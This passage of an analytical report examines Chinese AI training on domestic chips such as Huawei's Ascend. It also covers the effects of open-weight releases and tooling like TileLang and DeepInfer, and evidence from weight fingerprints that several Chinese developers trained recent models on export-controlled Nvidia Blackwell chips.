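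### Smaller models and partial runs

China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, trained its TeleChat3 family of mixture-of-experts models entirely on Ascend chips. Its training report describes models with 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters. The 105-billion version activates only 4.7 billion parameters per token, and China Telecom says it trained this version on 15 trillion tokens. That training would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 4% of the compute for LongCat-2.0.

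Baidu trained Qianfan-VL, a family of models that read images and documents, on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun P800 chips. This is useful evidence that a Chinese chip other than Huawei's can handle a large training job. Baidu reported a scaling efficiency of over 90%, meaning that the cluster did more than 90% of the work it would have done if adding chips caused no delays. But Baidu based the language part of each model on an existing model, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 for the smallest and Meta's Llama 3.1 for the two larger ones.

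GLM-Image, an image generator, has a similar history. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released it in January 2026 and said it was the first leading model of its kind trained entirely on Chinese chips. Z.ai used Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers and MindSpore software. A 9-billion-parameter part of the model lays out the image, and a 7-billion-parameter part renders it. Z.ai built the first part from GLM-4-9B, a language model it had already trained, so its claim covers the steps that turned GLM-4-9B into an image generator, not the earlier language pre-training.

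| Model | Parameters (active) | Chips | Stage of training on these chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | More than 50,000, probably Ascend | All, from scratch |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion (39 billion) | About 6,000 Ascend | All, from scratch |
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion (all) | 8,192 Ascend | All, from scratch |
| TeleChat3 | 105 billion (4.7 billion); larger versions exist | Ascend cluster | All, from scratch |
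| Qianfan-VL | 3, 8 and 70 billion (all) | More than 5,000 Kunlun P800 | Further training of existing language models |
| GLM-Image | 16 billion (all) | Ascend, number not disclosed | Image training, starting from an existing language model |

### Did Z.ai train GLM-5 on 100,000 Ascends?

Many articles and posts say that Z.ai trained GLM-5, the large language model it released in February 2026, on 100,000 Ascend chips. If they are right, the cluster was larger than Meituan's, and GLM-5 is important evidence because it was one of the best open-weight models at the time.

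Z.ai's technical report does not support this. Its section on Chinese chips describes how Z.ai adapted the finished model to run on processors from seven Chinese companies, including Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads. To run inference on Huawei's hardware, for example, the engineers compressed most of the parameters to 4 or 8 bits so that the model would fit on one machine, and wrote faster kernels for its sparse attention. The section is good evidence that Chinese chips can serve GLM-5, but it does not cover pre-training.

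GLM-5 would not have needed such a large cluster either. Training its 40 billion active parameters on 28.5 trillion tokens took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips running at the speed of Meituan's would have finished in 12 days. A company with that many chips might use them this way, but the model's size is no evidence that Z.ai did. The story may have started with GLM-Image, which Z.ai did train on Ascend chips a month earlier.

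### What the completed runs establish

Meituan, Huawei and China Telecom have all pre-trained large language models from scratch on Chinese chips. The models include both dense and mixture-of-experts designs, and the two largest runs took about 10²⁵ FLOP each. In the narrowest sense, then, Chinese developers no longer depend on foreign accelerators to pre-train a model at that scale.

Training a large model without Nvidia chips may still require unusual skill, or help from Huawei. Meituan had to rewrite basic operations and design parts of the model around its chips, work that a developer using Nvidia's hardware could mostly skip. The published runs also do not show how often an attempt succeeds, because companies publish their successes much more often than their failures. DeepSeek's reported failure with R2 became known only through the press.

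Meituan has not disclosed what it paid to train LongCat-2.0, but the speeds calculated above give a break-even price. Training took about 42 million chip-hours. H800s working as fast as DeepSeek's would have needed about 8.2 million, which would have cost $16.5 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. To match that, Meituan's chips would have to cost no more than 39 cents an hour, including electricity. A rich company might accept a higher cost, especially if it cannot buy enough Nvidia chips.

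Larger models are a more serious problem. This table shows how long some of the runs discussed earlier would take on Meituan's cluster at the speed it reached for LongCat-2.0:

| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on Meituan's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 5 weeks |
| Kimi K3 (middle estimate) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 11 weeks |
| Liang's largest model | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 19 months |
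| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Almost 5 years |

A model like Kimi K3 could be trained on Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that a developer would need about 27,000 of Huawei's newer 950DTs to pre-train it in 90 days, or 81,000 to do it in 30. Because the final run may be a fifth or less of the computing that a new model requires, he thinks the whole project would take 50,000 to 100,000 chips of that generation for much of a year.

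A training run the size of Grok 4's would need almost a million chips like Meituan's to finish in three months, and no one has shown that Chinese hardware and software can keep that many working on one job. The speed per chip would probably also fall as faults became more frequent.

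## What does releasing models openly add?

DeepSeek's engineering would have made its models cheap to train and run even if the company had kept them secret. Openness matters only when it gives another company something it would otherwise have had to develop, buy or do without. Open releases have given others tested methods, models that chipmakers could prepare to support, programming tools, and weights to run and adapt. Most of the examples come from DeepSeek because it publishes so much.

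### Tested methods

When DeepSeek introduced sparse attention in September 2025, it published the method, the weights of a large model that used it (V3.2-Exp) and the kernels that ran it. Five months later Z.ai used the same method in GLM-5. Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes three kernels that the company wrote to run the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. One scores the earlier tokens, another computes attention over the selected ones, and the third speeds up the preparatory steps of multi-head latent attention, another DeepSeek method.

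The method kept spreading. According to *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026), Tencent used a version of it in Hy4 and Moonshot used one in Kimi K3.1 Pro, while MiniMax and Alibaba developed their own variants.

Z.ai got both an idea and the results of a large-scale test of it, V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek had already paid for. But Z.ai still had to train GLM-5 and write the Ascend kernels itself.

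Meituan's experiments suggest how much compute it takes to check a published method. Zan and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion active parameters on 200 billion tokens of long text, and one with 27 billion on 120 billion tokens, switching both to sparse attention during training. By the rule of thumb, one run of each model takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP together, or 0.2% of the training compute for LongCat-2.0. The experiments used more than that, because the formula leaves out most of the attention computation and the team compared several versions, but the total was still small compared with a final training run. Meituan also didn't have to test the designs that DeepSeek tried and rejected, though outsiders cannot tell how many there were.

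American developers benefit from these publications too. DeepSeek's GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against other answers to the same question, so developers don't need to train a second model to predict the scores. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Meta's researchers built on GRPO, and quotes OpenAI's Jerry Tworek crediting it with speeding up reinforcement-learning research at most US laboratories. Because developers in both countries use GRPO, it does little to close the gap between them.

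Copying can also spread a method's weaknesses. *Average-Case Lower Bounds* is about the theoretical limits of sparse attention, and the question in its subtitle is whether those limits explain why open models are falling behind.

Developers reveal less about running large clusters. The weights of LongCat-2.0 do not contain Meituan's system for finding faulty chips or its changes to Huawei's communication software. Another company with 50,000 Ascend chips would need Meituan's code, some of its engineers, or a lot of practice. Some developers do share this kind of knowledge. Hugging Face points to Baidu's detailed reports on training Ernie and to verl, ByteDance's open-source software for reinforcement learning.

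### A common target for chipmakers

SiliconFlow, a Chinese cloud company, took a couple of weeks after R1's release in early 2025 to show the model running on Ascend chips. That September, Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, supported V3.2-Exp on the day it came out. Tom's Hardware reported that a third chipmaker, Hygon, had also prepared its accelerators for the model. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) adds that developers could reproduce the Huawei and Cambricon results because the software for running the model was released with the weights. Huawei and Cambricon had also adapted their chips to V4 by 24 April 2026, around the time of its release, according to a headline linked from 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件* (2026).

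Huawei almost certainly had access to DeepSeek's models before the public did, because kernels for a new kind of attention take time to write. DeepSeek could have given it the same access to a closed model, so openness was not the only reason Huawei could support the models on the day they were released. The public release let any cloud company use Huawei's work, and let chipmakers without early access start on their own. They have a good reason to do so when many customers want to run the same model. Same-day support is also no longer limited to DeepSeek's models. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported a recent SenseTime model from its first day.

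Open releases suit Huawei's strategy because popular open models give it a way to demonstrate how well its Ascend chips run other developers' models. Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that its computing business aims to become like Nvidia. According to 华尔街见闻's *华为高层内部万字长文*, he said that the business's main strength was helping customers build good models rather than having its own, and that any model in the world should run efficiently on Ascend.

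DeepSeek has also chosen number formats with Chinese chips in mind. It wrote that the 8-bit format in V3.1, released in August 2025, was meant for "next-gen domestic chips". Like V3, V3.1 stores numbers in small blocks, each with a scale, but it limits the scales to powers of two. A chip can then apply a scale by changing an exponent, which is simpler than a full multiplication. However, Nvidia's Blackwell chips support the same kind of scaling, so the choice did not favour Chinese chips over Nvidia's newest ones.

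V4 stores most of its experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that "future hardware" could in theory process them a third more efficiently, but does not specify that this hardware would be Chinese.

Nvidia's engineers also optimize their software for open models. Shan and colleagues found that within about six weeks of V4's release, better software raised the output of B200s running V4-Pro from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt. On the B300, output tripled in less than a week, largely because of a kernel that DeepSeek itself had published. People who want to run a Chinese model therefore have a good reason to buy Nvidia chips, if they are allowed to.

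### How TileLang loosens the hold of CUDA

TileLang is an open-source programming language for writing kernels. A team at Peking University created it, and DeepSeek adopted it and helped develop it further.

Matrix multiplication is an example of what TileLang simplifies. To multiply two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, a programmer can divide the result into 1,024 square tiles of 128 × 128 and assign each to a different part of the chip. Each part loads matching blocks of the two matrices into fast memory and uses each number 128 times before discarding it. Without tiles, the chip might have to fetch the same number from slower memory repeatedly. The programmer also has to schedule the next blocks to load while the chip works on the current ones. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* reports that the code for this usually takes more than 500 lines in CUDA, but about 30 in TileLang.

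The language separates the calculation from its scheduling. A developer describes what should happen to each tile, and can then specify which memory holds it, how to divide the work and how many blocks to load in advance. The compiler fills in details such as synchronisation and translates the program for a particular chip. The original paper, *TileLang* (2025), describes output for Nvidia and AMD chips and ordinary processors. The newer Ascend version uses Ascend C, Huawei's low-level language.

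Liang told investors that CUDA's advantage was disappearing quickly. In the quotations that 凤凰网科技 selected, his two main reasons are that AI can now write code and that TileLang makes it fast to rewrite software built for Nvidia. He expected it to be clear within a year that the software for Chinese chips was no longer a problem. Guo told Huawei's new employees that faster technical change might weaken CUDA's position, but he was citing Liang, so this is not an independent judgement. Both men work for companies that would benefit if CUDA's position weakened.

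AMD's experience with V4 is better evidence. Shan and colleagues describe how AMD's engineers used TileLang to write some of the kernels that sped up the model, so TileLang helped on hardware other than Nvidia's. A few weeks later, though, the engineers rewrote the main attention kernel in Triton, a rival language from OpenAI.

A program that works on several chips may not be fast on all of them. The Shenzhen team that trained V4-Pro on Ascends reports in *SLAI T-Rex* that optimizing kernels for the 910C is "fundamentally different" from doing so in CUDA. The best tile shapes, loop order and number of memory buffers depend on the chip. The team built an AI agent, AuraKernel, to search for good settings, which supports Liang's point about AI-written code. But the team also found that such agents struggle with Ascend because its design and programming language are uncommon, and that much of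 the tuning still depends on experts' rules of thumb.

### The tools DeepSeek released for Ascend

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released TileLang for Ascend and five code libraries, each matching one it had published for Nvidia's chips. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) reports that Huawei helped develop them and that the two companies also worked on a superpod of 128 Ascend 950s. DeepSeek released DeepInfer, its model-serving system, in October.

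| Tool | What it does | Use |
|---|---|---|
| TileLang | Lets developers write their own kernels | Training and inference |
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices | Training and inference |
| DeepEP | Moves data between chips, for example from tokens to experts | Training and inference |
| TileKernels | Handles simpler calculations and moves data in memory | Training and inference |
| FlashMLA | Calculates sparse attention | Training and inference |
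| DeepSelect | Picks out data, such as the highest-scoring tokens | Training and inference |
| DeepInfer | Runs a finished model for many users | Inference only |

龙 describes the five libraries as covering the core of both training and inference in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, and this report follows that classification. DeepSeek did not specify which libraries include the backward kernels that training needs. It did say, according to 杨 (2026) in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, that TileLang handles most of the operations in V4's training and that every TileLang kernel DeepSeek uses in training now has a fast Ascend counterpart.

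If so, DeepSeek has removed one obstacle the Shenzhen team faced a few months earlier, when Ascend chips had no dedicated kernels for V4's newer operations. A developer could now train a similar model on Ascend 950s without writing all of those kernels. The release helps less with the older 910B and 910C, on which Chinese developers have done most of their published training. DeepSeek reports that the libraries came close to the hardware's limits in several important tests, but it tested individual operations, not a whole training run.

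雷峰网 also warns that a small mistake in moving from Nvidia's communication library to Huawei's could ruin a training run without anyone noticing. It adds that DeepSeek still trains mainly on Nvidia's chips.

### What DeepInfer achieves on Ascend

DeepSeek released DeepInfer on 20 October with support for both Nvidia and Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it added the code it uses on Ascend 950s to serve customers of V4.1-Flash, a newer and relatively small model. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use.

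The new code draws on the September libraries. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek combined many small operations, so that most of the model's layers need only 15 kernels to process a prompt and 11 to write a token. A chipmaker that adapts the model therefore has fewer kernels to write, though each is more complicated.

DeepSeek published measurements from its own service and included an unnamed rival chip for comparison. 中华网's *华为昇腾概念股14股涨停 开源代码推动市场反应* (2026) reports that the industry generally believes the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

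| Measurement | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Output speed for each request | 138 tokens a second | 239 tokens a second |
| Revenue per card per hour, at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2% of them, leaving about 2,700 new tokens per request. This helps explain the short wait. A company whose users send mostly new text would respond more slowly and earn less per card. The figures cover only two hours of operation, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

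The rival earned 2.7 times as much per card, close to the roughly three-to-one ratio Cunningham had modelled for inference on a GB300 and a 950DT. It also generated text faster for each user. Operators can usually serve more people at once at a lower speed for each, so the rival's advantage would probably be larger if both chips ran at 138 tokens a second.

DeepSeek said in its announcement, reposted in 金融界's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), that it hoped the code would help more teams use Chinese chips. An analyst told Chu that small companies would no longer have to start from scratch. That is plausible for a company that wants to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend 950s, but the release supports no other model or Chinese chip so far, and DeepInfer does not train models.

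### Weights that others run and adapt

When users or other companies run a model on their own machines, they use none of its developer's chips. Suppose DeepSeek's customers need 10 trillion tokens a day and other companies start serving 4 trillion of them. DeepSeek then needs 40% fewer chips for inference and can use the freed chips for research, or for training if they are suitable.

The other companies still need chips, possibly more than DeepSeek would need for the same work. Liang said that serving the models probably cost companies such as Alibaba and Tencent several times as much as it cost DeepSeek, because they lacked its optimisations. If they needed three times as much chip time per token, those 4 trillion tokens would take as much computing as 12 trillion on DeepSeek's systems, raising the total from the equivalent of 10 trillion tokens to 18 trillion. Self-hosting in China could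 therefore free DeepSeek's chips while making the national shortage worse.

When operators abroad host Chinese open models, they use computing power outside China, so Chinese companies have to supply less of it. These operators can buy Nvidia's best chips, so hosting the models may add to Nvidia's sales.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much computing open release saves a developer. Hugging Face reported in a 2026 article that models with 0.5 to 30 billion parameters are the most practical to run locally, and that the Qwen model with the most derivatives has 0.5 billion. Millions of downloads of a model that small may spare Alibaba less computing than one large company running a trillion-parameter model itself.

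Open weights can save much more computing when another team wants to adapt a model. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Shenzhen team started from the downloaded weights and used about a thousand Ascend 910Cs. Repeating the pre-training on a thousand of these chips would have taken around 14 months at the best utilisation the team reached. A developer who wants a better base model will still have to pre-train one.

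Guo also sees limits to adaptation. He told Huawei's employees that most leading open models come with weights only, so companies still have trouble training them further, and that developers are slow to release data. He preferred Huawei to have its own models for phones and self-driving cars, and said Huawei Cloud also needed its own to remain competitive. These views come from a company that sells both chips and models, but they fit the experience of the Shenzhen team, which had to do a great deal of engineering even with the weights.

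Liang agreed that the barrier to using an open model was high, even when its developer shared everything. He said his only worry about competitors deploying DeepSeek's models was that they might get details wrong and end up with worse results or higher costs.

### Does giving models away reduce the money for chips?

Anyone can sell access to an open-weight model without paying for its training, which limits what the developer can charge. Liang replied to investors that openness has no effect while DeepSeek makes "six times" its costs, but would have one if the company tried to make a hundred times its costs. He added that releasing the models had not visibly hurt DeepSeek's consumer service in 2025.

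Liang's argument depends on competitors' costs. Suppose DeepSeek spends 1 yuan to serve some number of tokens and charges 6. A competitor with costs of 7 yuan could not undercut DeepSeek without losing money, but one with costs of 4 yuan could charge 5 and still make a profit. Liang's claim is believable if other companies are much less efficient or if customers prefer to buy from DeepSeek. DeepInfer may reduce DeepSeek's efficiency advantage, because it gives competitors some of the optimisations that lowered DeepSeek's costs.

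Even with high margins, DeepSeek's sales are small compared with the cost of hardware. Liang thought annual revenue from selling access to its models could reach several hundred million dollars in 2026 if the company could get more chips. 雷峰网 cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had ordered $2.56 billion worth of Ascend chips. Investors have to cover much of the difference. Meinhardt and colleagues consider it uncertain whether Chinese companies' ways of making money from open models will last.

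A closed model might earn more per user but attract fewer users, chipmakers and researchers. Liang said that DeepSeek could not organise its staff without the vision behind the company, and that this vision required openness. If he is right, closing the models could drive away some of the people who make them efficient.

### Evidence on the size of these effects

Hugging Face's two articles use examples and the timing of events as evidence for several of these benefits, but don't measure them. The 2025 article says only that a shortage of computing power "likely" encouraged the innovations that Chinese developers later shared.

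Hosting companies could help measure some of the effects by reporting how many tokens they process with Chinese models and on which chips. It is harder to estimate how many experiments Z.ai would have needed without DeepSeek's work, or what DeepSeek would earn with closed models, because neither scenario happened.

DeepInfer offers an unusually direct test of what open release adds. DeepSeek reached its reported speeds on the Ascend 950DT before it published the code, so those speeds reflect its own engineering. If other companies now reach similar speeds on the same chips sooner than they could have alone, the time saved will be due to openness.

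## Which chips do the leading Chinese developers still train on?

Most leading Chinese developers still seem to train their best models on Nvidia chips. The main exception is LongCat-2.0, which Meituan trained on Chinese chips. Since April 2026, at least four developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, appear to have moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government would normally refuse to license for export to China.

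Developers rarely name their chips, so much of the evidence comes from outsiders. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no hardware information for at least 40% of top models, and Nvidia's chips appeared most often in the rest. Z.ai was the only notable laboratory whose training documents recorded Huawei's Ascend chips, though Hugging Face notes that some information appears only in Chinese-language announcements.

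Blablová and Rahman counted 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, came out only in January 2024.

### Traces of the chip in a model's weights

A model's parameters start as random numbers, which training gradually changes. Software generates these numbers from a value called a seed and divides the work among the chip's cores, so the same seed gives a different arrangement of numbers on chips with different core counts. After training, the parameters still slightly resemble their starting values, and the resemblance is measurable across billions of parameters.

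*Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026, reports that six Chinese models matched Blackwell chips. Will DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced traces in the models' published weights. With that many attempts, chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 standard deviations. The strongest match for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

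| Developer | Earlier model matching Hopper, the previous generation | First models matching Blackwell | Estimated Blackwell GPUs for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1,000–1,500 for Flash; 2,000–2,500 for Pro |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 500–600 |
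| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 1,100–1,650 |

A match shows which kind of chip generated the starting values. A developer could generate them on one kind of chip and train on another, but would usually have little reason to. Specially configured AMD chips could produce the same pattern. DePue ruled them out for V4-Flash and considers them very unlikely for the other five models. The weights do not show where the chips were, how the developer got access to them or whether anyone broke the law.

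DePue estimated the number of GPUs from each model's training compute, assuming 35% utilisation and, for most models, a run of two to three months. The estimates are very uncertain (1,000 to 8,000 GPUs for K3), but the central estimate for K3 agrees with Cunningham's figures. These suggest that pre-training K3 in three months would in theory take about 2,800 GB300s or about 27,000 of Huawei's 950DTs. A developer that can get 3,000 Blackwells therefore doesn't have to build and run a Huawei cluster with roughly ten times as many chips.

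### How DeepSeek trained V4

DeepSeek kept working with Huawei after reportedly failing to train R2 on Ascend chips in 2025. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems supported the model and that its chips had been used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, according to a Reuters report carried by the Daily Star, *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Cunningham points out that Huawei did not say which stage of training used its chips.

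The pre-training section of DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, gives the amount of data, batch sizes and learning rates, but does not name the chip. Other sections suggest that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips. It built the training system on the one it had developed for V3, which ran on Nvidia H800s. The report also says that the calculations for adjusting attention store results separately for each "SM", Nvidia's term for a GPU core.

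The report mentions Ascend chips when describing a method for hiding communication delays. The method divides the experts into small groups, so that a chip can calculate with one group while it exchanges data for others. DeepSeek tested this on Nvidia and Ascend chips and reported speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general inference, and up to 1.96 times for work such as generating answers in reinforcement learning. Huawei's contribution to V4-Flash may have been that kind of work, which suits Ascend chips better than pre-training does.

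Before V4 came out, US officials alleged that DeepSeek used Blackwells. TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026) summarises a February Reuters report in which a senior official said so. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* put the number of chips at several thousand, which is close to DePue's later estimate from the weights. Together, the official's claim, the news report and the weights make it very likely that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Blackwells, since they are different kinds of evidence. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, while V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, so DeepSeek probably had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system.

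During V4's training, the prediction error repeatedly jumped, and restoring an earlier copy of the model did not keep the jumps from recurring. DeepSeek found that they coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. It stabilized the run by limiting those values and, after a jump, temporarily using a slightly older copy of the parameters to choose experts. On a less familiar chip, the engineers would also have had to work out whether the hardware or its software was causing the problem. This is a good reason to reserve the most reliable chips for the largest runs, as Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot do.

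### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

The 50,000 Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and High-Flyer in early 2025 included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. If the other 30,000 were H20s, with 15% of the H100's speed, the total was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. That is much closer than 50,000 to Liang's later figure of about 20,000 H-series equivalents.

The estimates still conflict, because Liang said most of DeepSeek's chips had arrived in the previous month or two. That implies DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H-equivalents before those deliveries, unless Liang left out High-Flyer's chips or rented ones. That would still have been enough to train V4-Pro. A GB300 does 16-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells in DePue's estimate equal roughly 5,000 to 6,000 H100s.

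It is also unclear whether Liang's 20,000 included DeepSeek's allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips. He equated the Huawei chips to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series, or about 10,000 H100s, so they could account for half the total. But he said that Huawei's 950 superpods would not be available until the third or fourth quarter of 2026. If the allocation consisted of 950s, most had probably not arrived yet, and more of the new chips would have been Nvidia's.

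### The plan to train V5 on Huawei's chips

Liang told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. On 3 November the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing several industry sources, reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next major model, V5, on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Huawei's chips have already handled some post-training, but the news agency Cailianshe reported that DeepSeek would use them for pre-training. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the Ascend 950 would be the main training chip.

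凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) relays a September report that DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned to go up to 8 trillion. The article suggests that the 2-trillion-parameter model may be V4.1 Pro, but it does not establish which chips DeepSeek is using to train it.

DeepSeek's allocation from Huawei would be large enough for a serious attempt at pre-training a large model. Under Cunningham's assumptions for a well-run cluster, 16,000 950DTs would take about two months to pre-train a model the size of V4-Pro, or about five months for one the size of Kimi K3. The estimates assume that all 16,000 chips are 950DTs and that DeepSeek uses none of them to serve customers. The $2.56 billion Ascend order that Bloomberg reported could provide many more chips.

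V4's design also suits the fast links in Huawei's superpods. Each time V4-Pro sends a token to an expert, it performs 6*hd* operations and moves 3*h* bytes between chips, where *h* is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and *d*, the width of the expert, is 3,072:

6*hd* ÷ 3*h* = 2*d* = 6,144 operations per byte

A chip can therefore complete the exchange while it calculates if its links carry at least one byte for every 6,144 operations. An Ascend 950 performs up to 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it needs about 160 gigabytes a second of bandwidth. Huawei plans to give each chip in its Atlas 950 1,000 gigabytes a second. A GB300 is five times as fast, so it needs about 810 gigabytes a second, and its links within the rack carry 900.

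Slow links, one of the reported reasons for the R2 failure, should not limit Huawei's chips for this part of the work, at least between nearby chips. The chips' slower arithmetic and the limited experience of training on them remain disadvantages. Huawei may also adapt its later chips to DeepSeek's needs, since Hess (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* that DeepSeek is helping to influence their design.

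Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, expect DeepSeek to be "primarily using Huawei's stack" in 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek could fit that description and still need Nvidia, for example if it served all its customers on Huawei's Ascend chips but pre-trained on a few thousand Nvidia Blackwells. Shan and Patel think each company supplies what the other lacks. DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing it needs, and Huawei has no frontier laboratory of its own to show what its chips can do.

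A completed V5 training run would be important evidence, especially if DeepSeek published how many chips the run used and how long it took. The run is still only planned, and DeepSeek's previous attempt to train on Ascend chips also had Huawei's support.

### Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance

Moonshot disclosed that it trained Kimi K2 and K2.5 on H800s. K3 is consistent with training on GB200s or GB300s. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports that the US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds.

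The weights may also show when Moonshot switched from Hopper to Blackwell chips. Kimi K2.7-Code, posted six weeks before K3, is mostly built on older weights that match Hopper chips, but a small part matches the B200 or B300, which are Blackwell chips. K3.1 Pro has the same seed as K3, so it may be K3 with more post-training rather than a second large Blackwell run.

There is less evidence about Alibaba. The newest Qwen model that DePue could analyze matches Hopper chips, but H800s, H100s and H200s all leave the same pattern. Alibaba could have bought H800s legally before November 2023, and some companies have bought H200s legally in 2026, so a Hopper match is not evidence of a violation. 凤凰网 notes that Alibaba had not advertised training its larger Qwen 3.8 Max on Chinese chips, and Moonshot had not done so for K3. A Chinese company that had trained on Chinese chips would have good reason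 to publicize it, so their silence is weak evidence that they used Nvidia chips.

The newest GLM model from Z.ai that can be inspected is also consistent with training on Nvidia's Hopper chips. The GLM-5 technical report supports this, since it describes using Chinese chips only for inference. The exception is Z.ai's image generator, GLM-Image, which was trained on Huawei's Ascend chips.

ByteDance does not release the weights of its leading Doubao models. Blablová and Rahman report that in 2025 ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* describes a more recent ByteDance advertisement for an engineer to speed up inference using CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Another post involved making different kinds of chips work together. If ByteDance still relies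 on Nvidia for some inference, where Chinese chips compete best, it has probably not moved its largest training runs to Chinese chips.

| Developer | Recent models | Most likely training chips | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash and V4-Pro | Nvidia Blackwell, with Huawei for part of Flash | Strong |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Nvidia Blackwell | Strong |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Nvidia Hopper | Moderate; unclear for Qwen 3.8 Max |
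| Z.ai | GLM | Nvidia Hopper | Moderate |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Nvidia, generation unknown | Weak |

### Older chips and licensed sales

Chinese companies legally bought a lot of Nvidia hardware before the rules tightened. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally in 2024, mostly H20s and H800s. These chips are less useful for training than their number suggests, since a million H20s would have about the same arithmetic speed as 150,000 H100s.

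Companies can still legally use the chips they bought legally, but those chips are ageing. Liang expected an Nvidia chip to last about five years, so H800s from 2023 would reach that age in 2028.

Licensed sales have added newer chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-family chips to China in the quarter ending in October 2026, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. If each worked as fast as DeepSeek's H800s did on V3, together they could pre-train K3 in about ten days, or the 800-billion-parameter model Liang described in about eleven weeks. But several companies probably shared them, and some would have been used for inference. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them.

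### Renting computing power abroad

A Chinese developer can also train on chips that never enter China, by sending its code and data to a foreign data centre and downloading the finished weights. The largest known example involves ByteDance. DePue cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips, costing more than $2.5 billion, were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. A cluster of that size could in theory pre-train K3 in about a week, by Cunningham's figures for the GB300. ByteDance may use the cluster for other work, including serving customers outside China.

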